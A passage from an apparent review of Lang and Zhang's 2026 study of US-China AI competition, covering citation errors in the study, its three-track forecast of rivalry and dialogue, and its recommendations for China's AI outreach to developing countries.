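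Some of the references are unreliable too. The footnote for a RAND report on information warfare in the Indo-Pacific leads to a Carnegie article about AI on the battlefield. The text credits Carnegie with a report on exporting American AI, but the footnote lists it as a Foundation for American Innovation report. These errors do not change the totals, but anyone using a particular claim should check the original.

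Lang and Zhang give their own views mostly at the end, where they predict that relations between China and the West will run along three tracks at once: tighter controls on chips, cloud computing, frontier models and military uses; competition to supply developing countries with AI and set the standards for it; and limited room for talks on catastrophic risk, the verification of models and nuclear stability.

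Some work on the third track is under way. Tsinghua University's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (AI development, applications and governance in China and the United States, 2026) notes that the two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. Tsinghua and Brookings had already held fourteen rounds of unofficial dialogue on AI and security since 2019.

Lang and Zhang recommend that China take a calm view of the rivalry, share its experience of AI governance through the digital part of the Belt and Road programme, and offer solutions to developing countries. They also want Chinese rules to be more compatible with other countries' rules, so that each side can recognise the other's. The stated aim is to expand the global influence of China's "technology ecosystem and governance rules".

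They report that American think tanks recommend much the same for the United States. This advice is also franker than the 2025 essay, in which Lang presented China's work with developing countries as a matter of responsibility and cooperation. In the 2026 study, Lang describes the same kind of work as a contest for markets and standards, and advises China on how to do well in it. The two motives are compatible, since a country can help its neighbours and gain customers at the same time.
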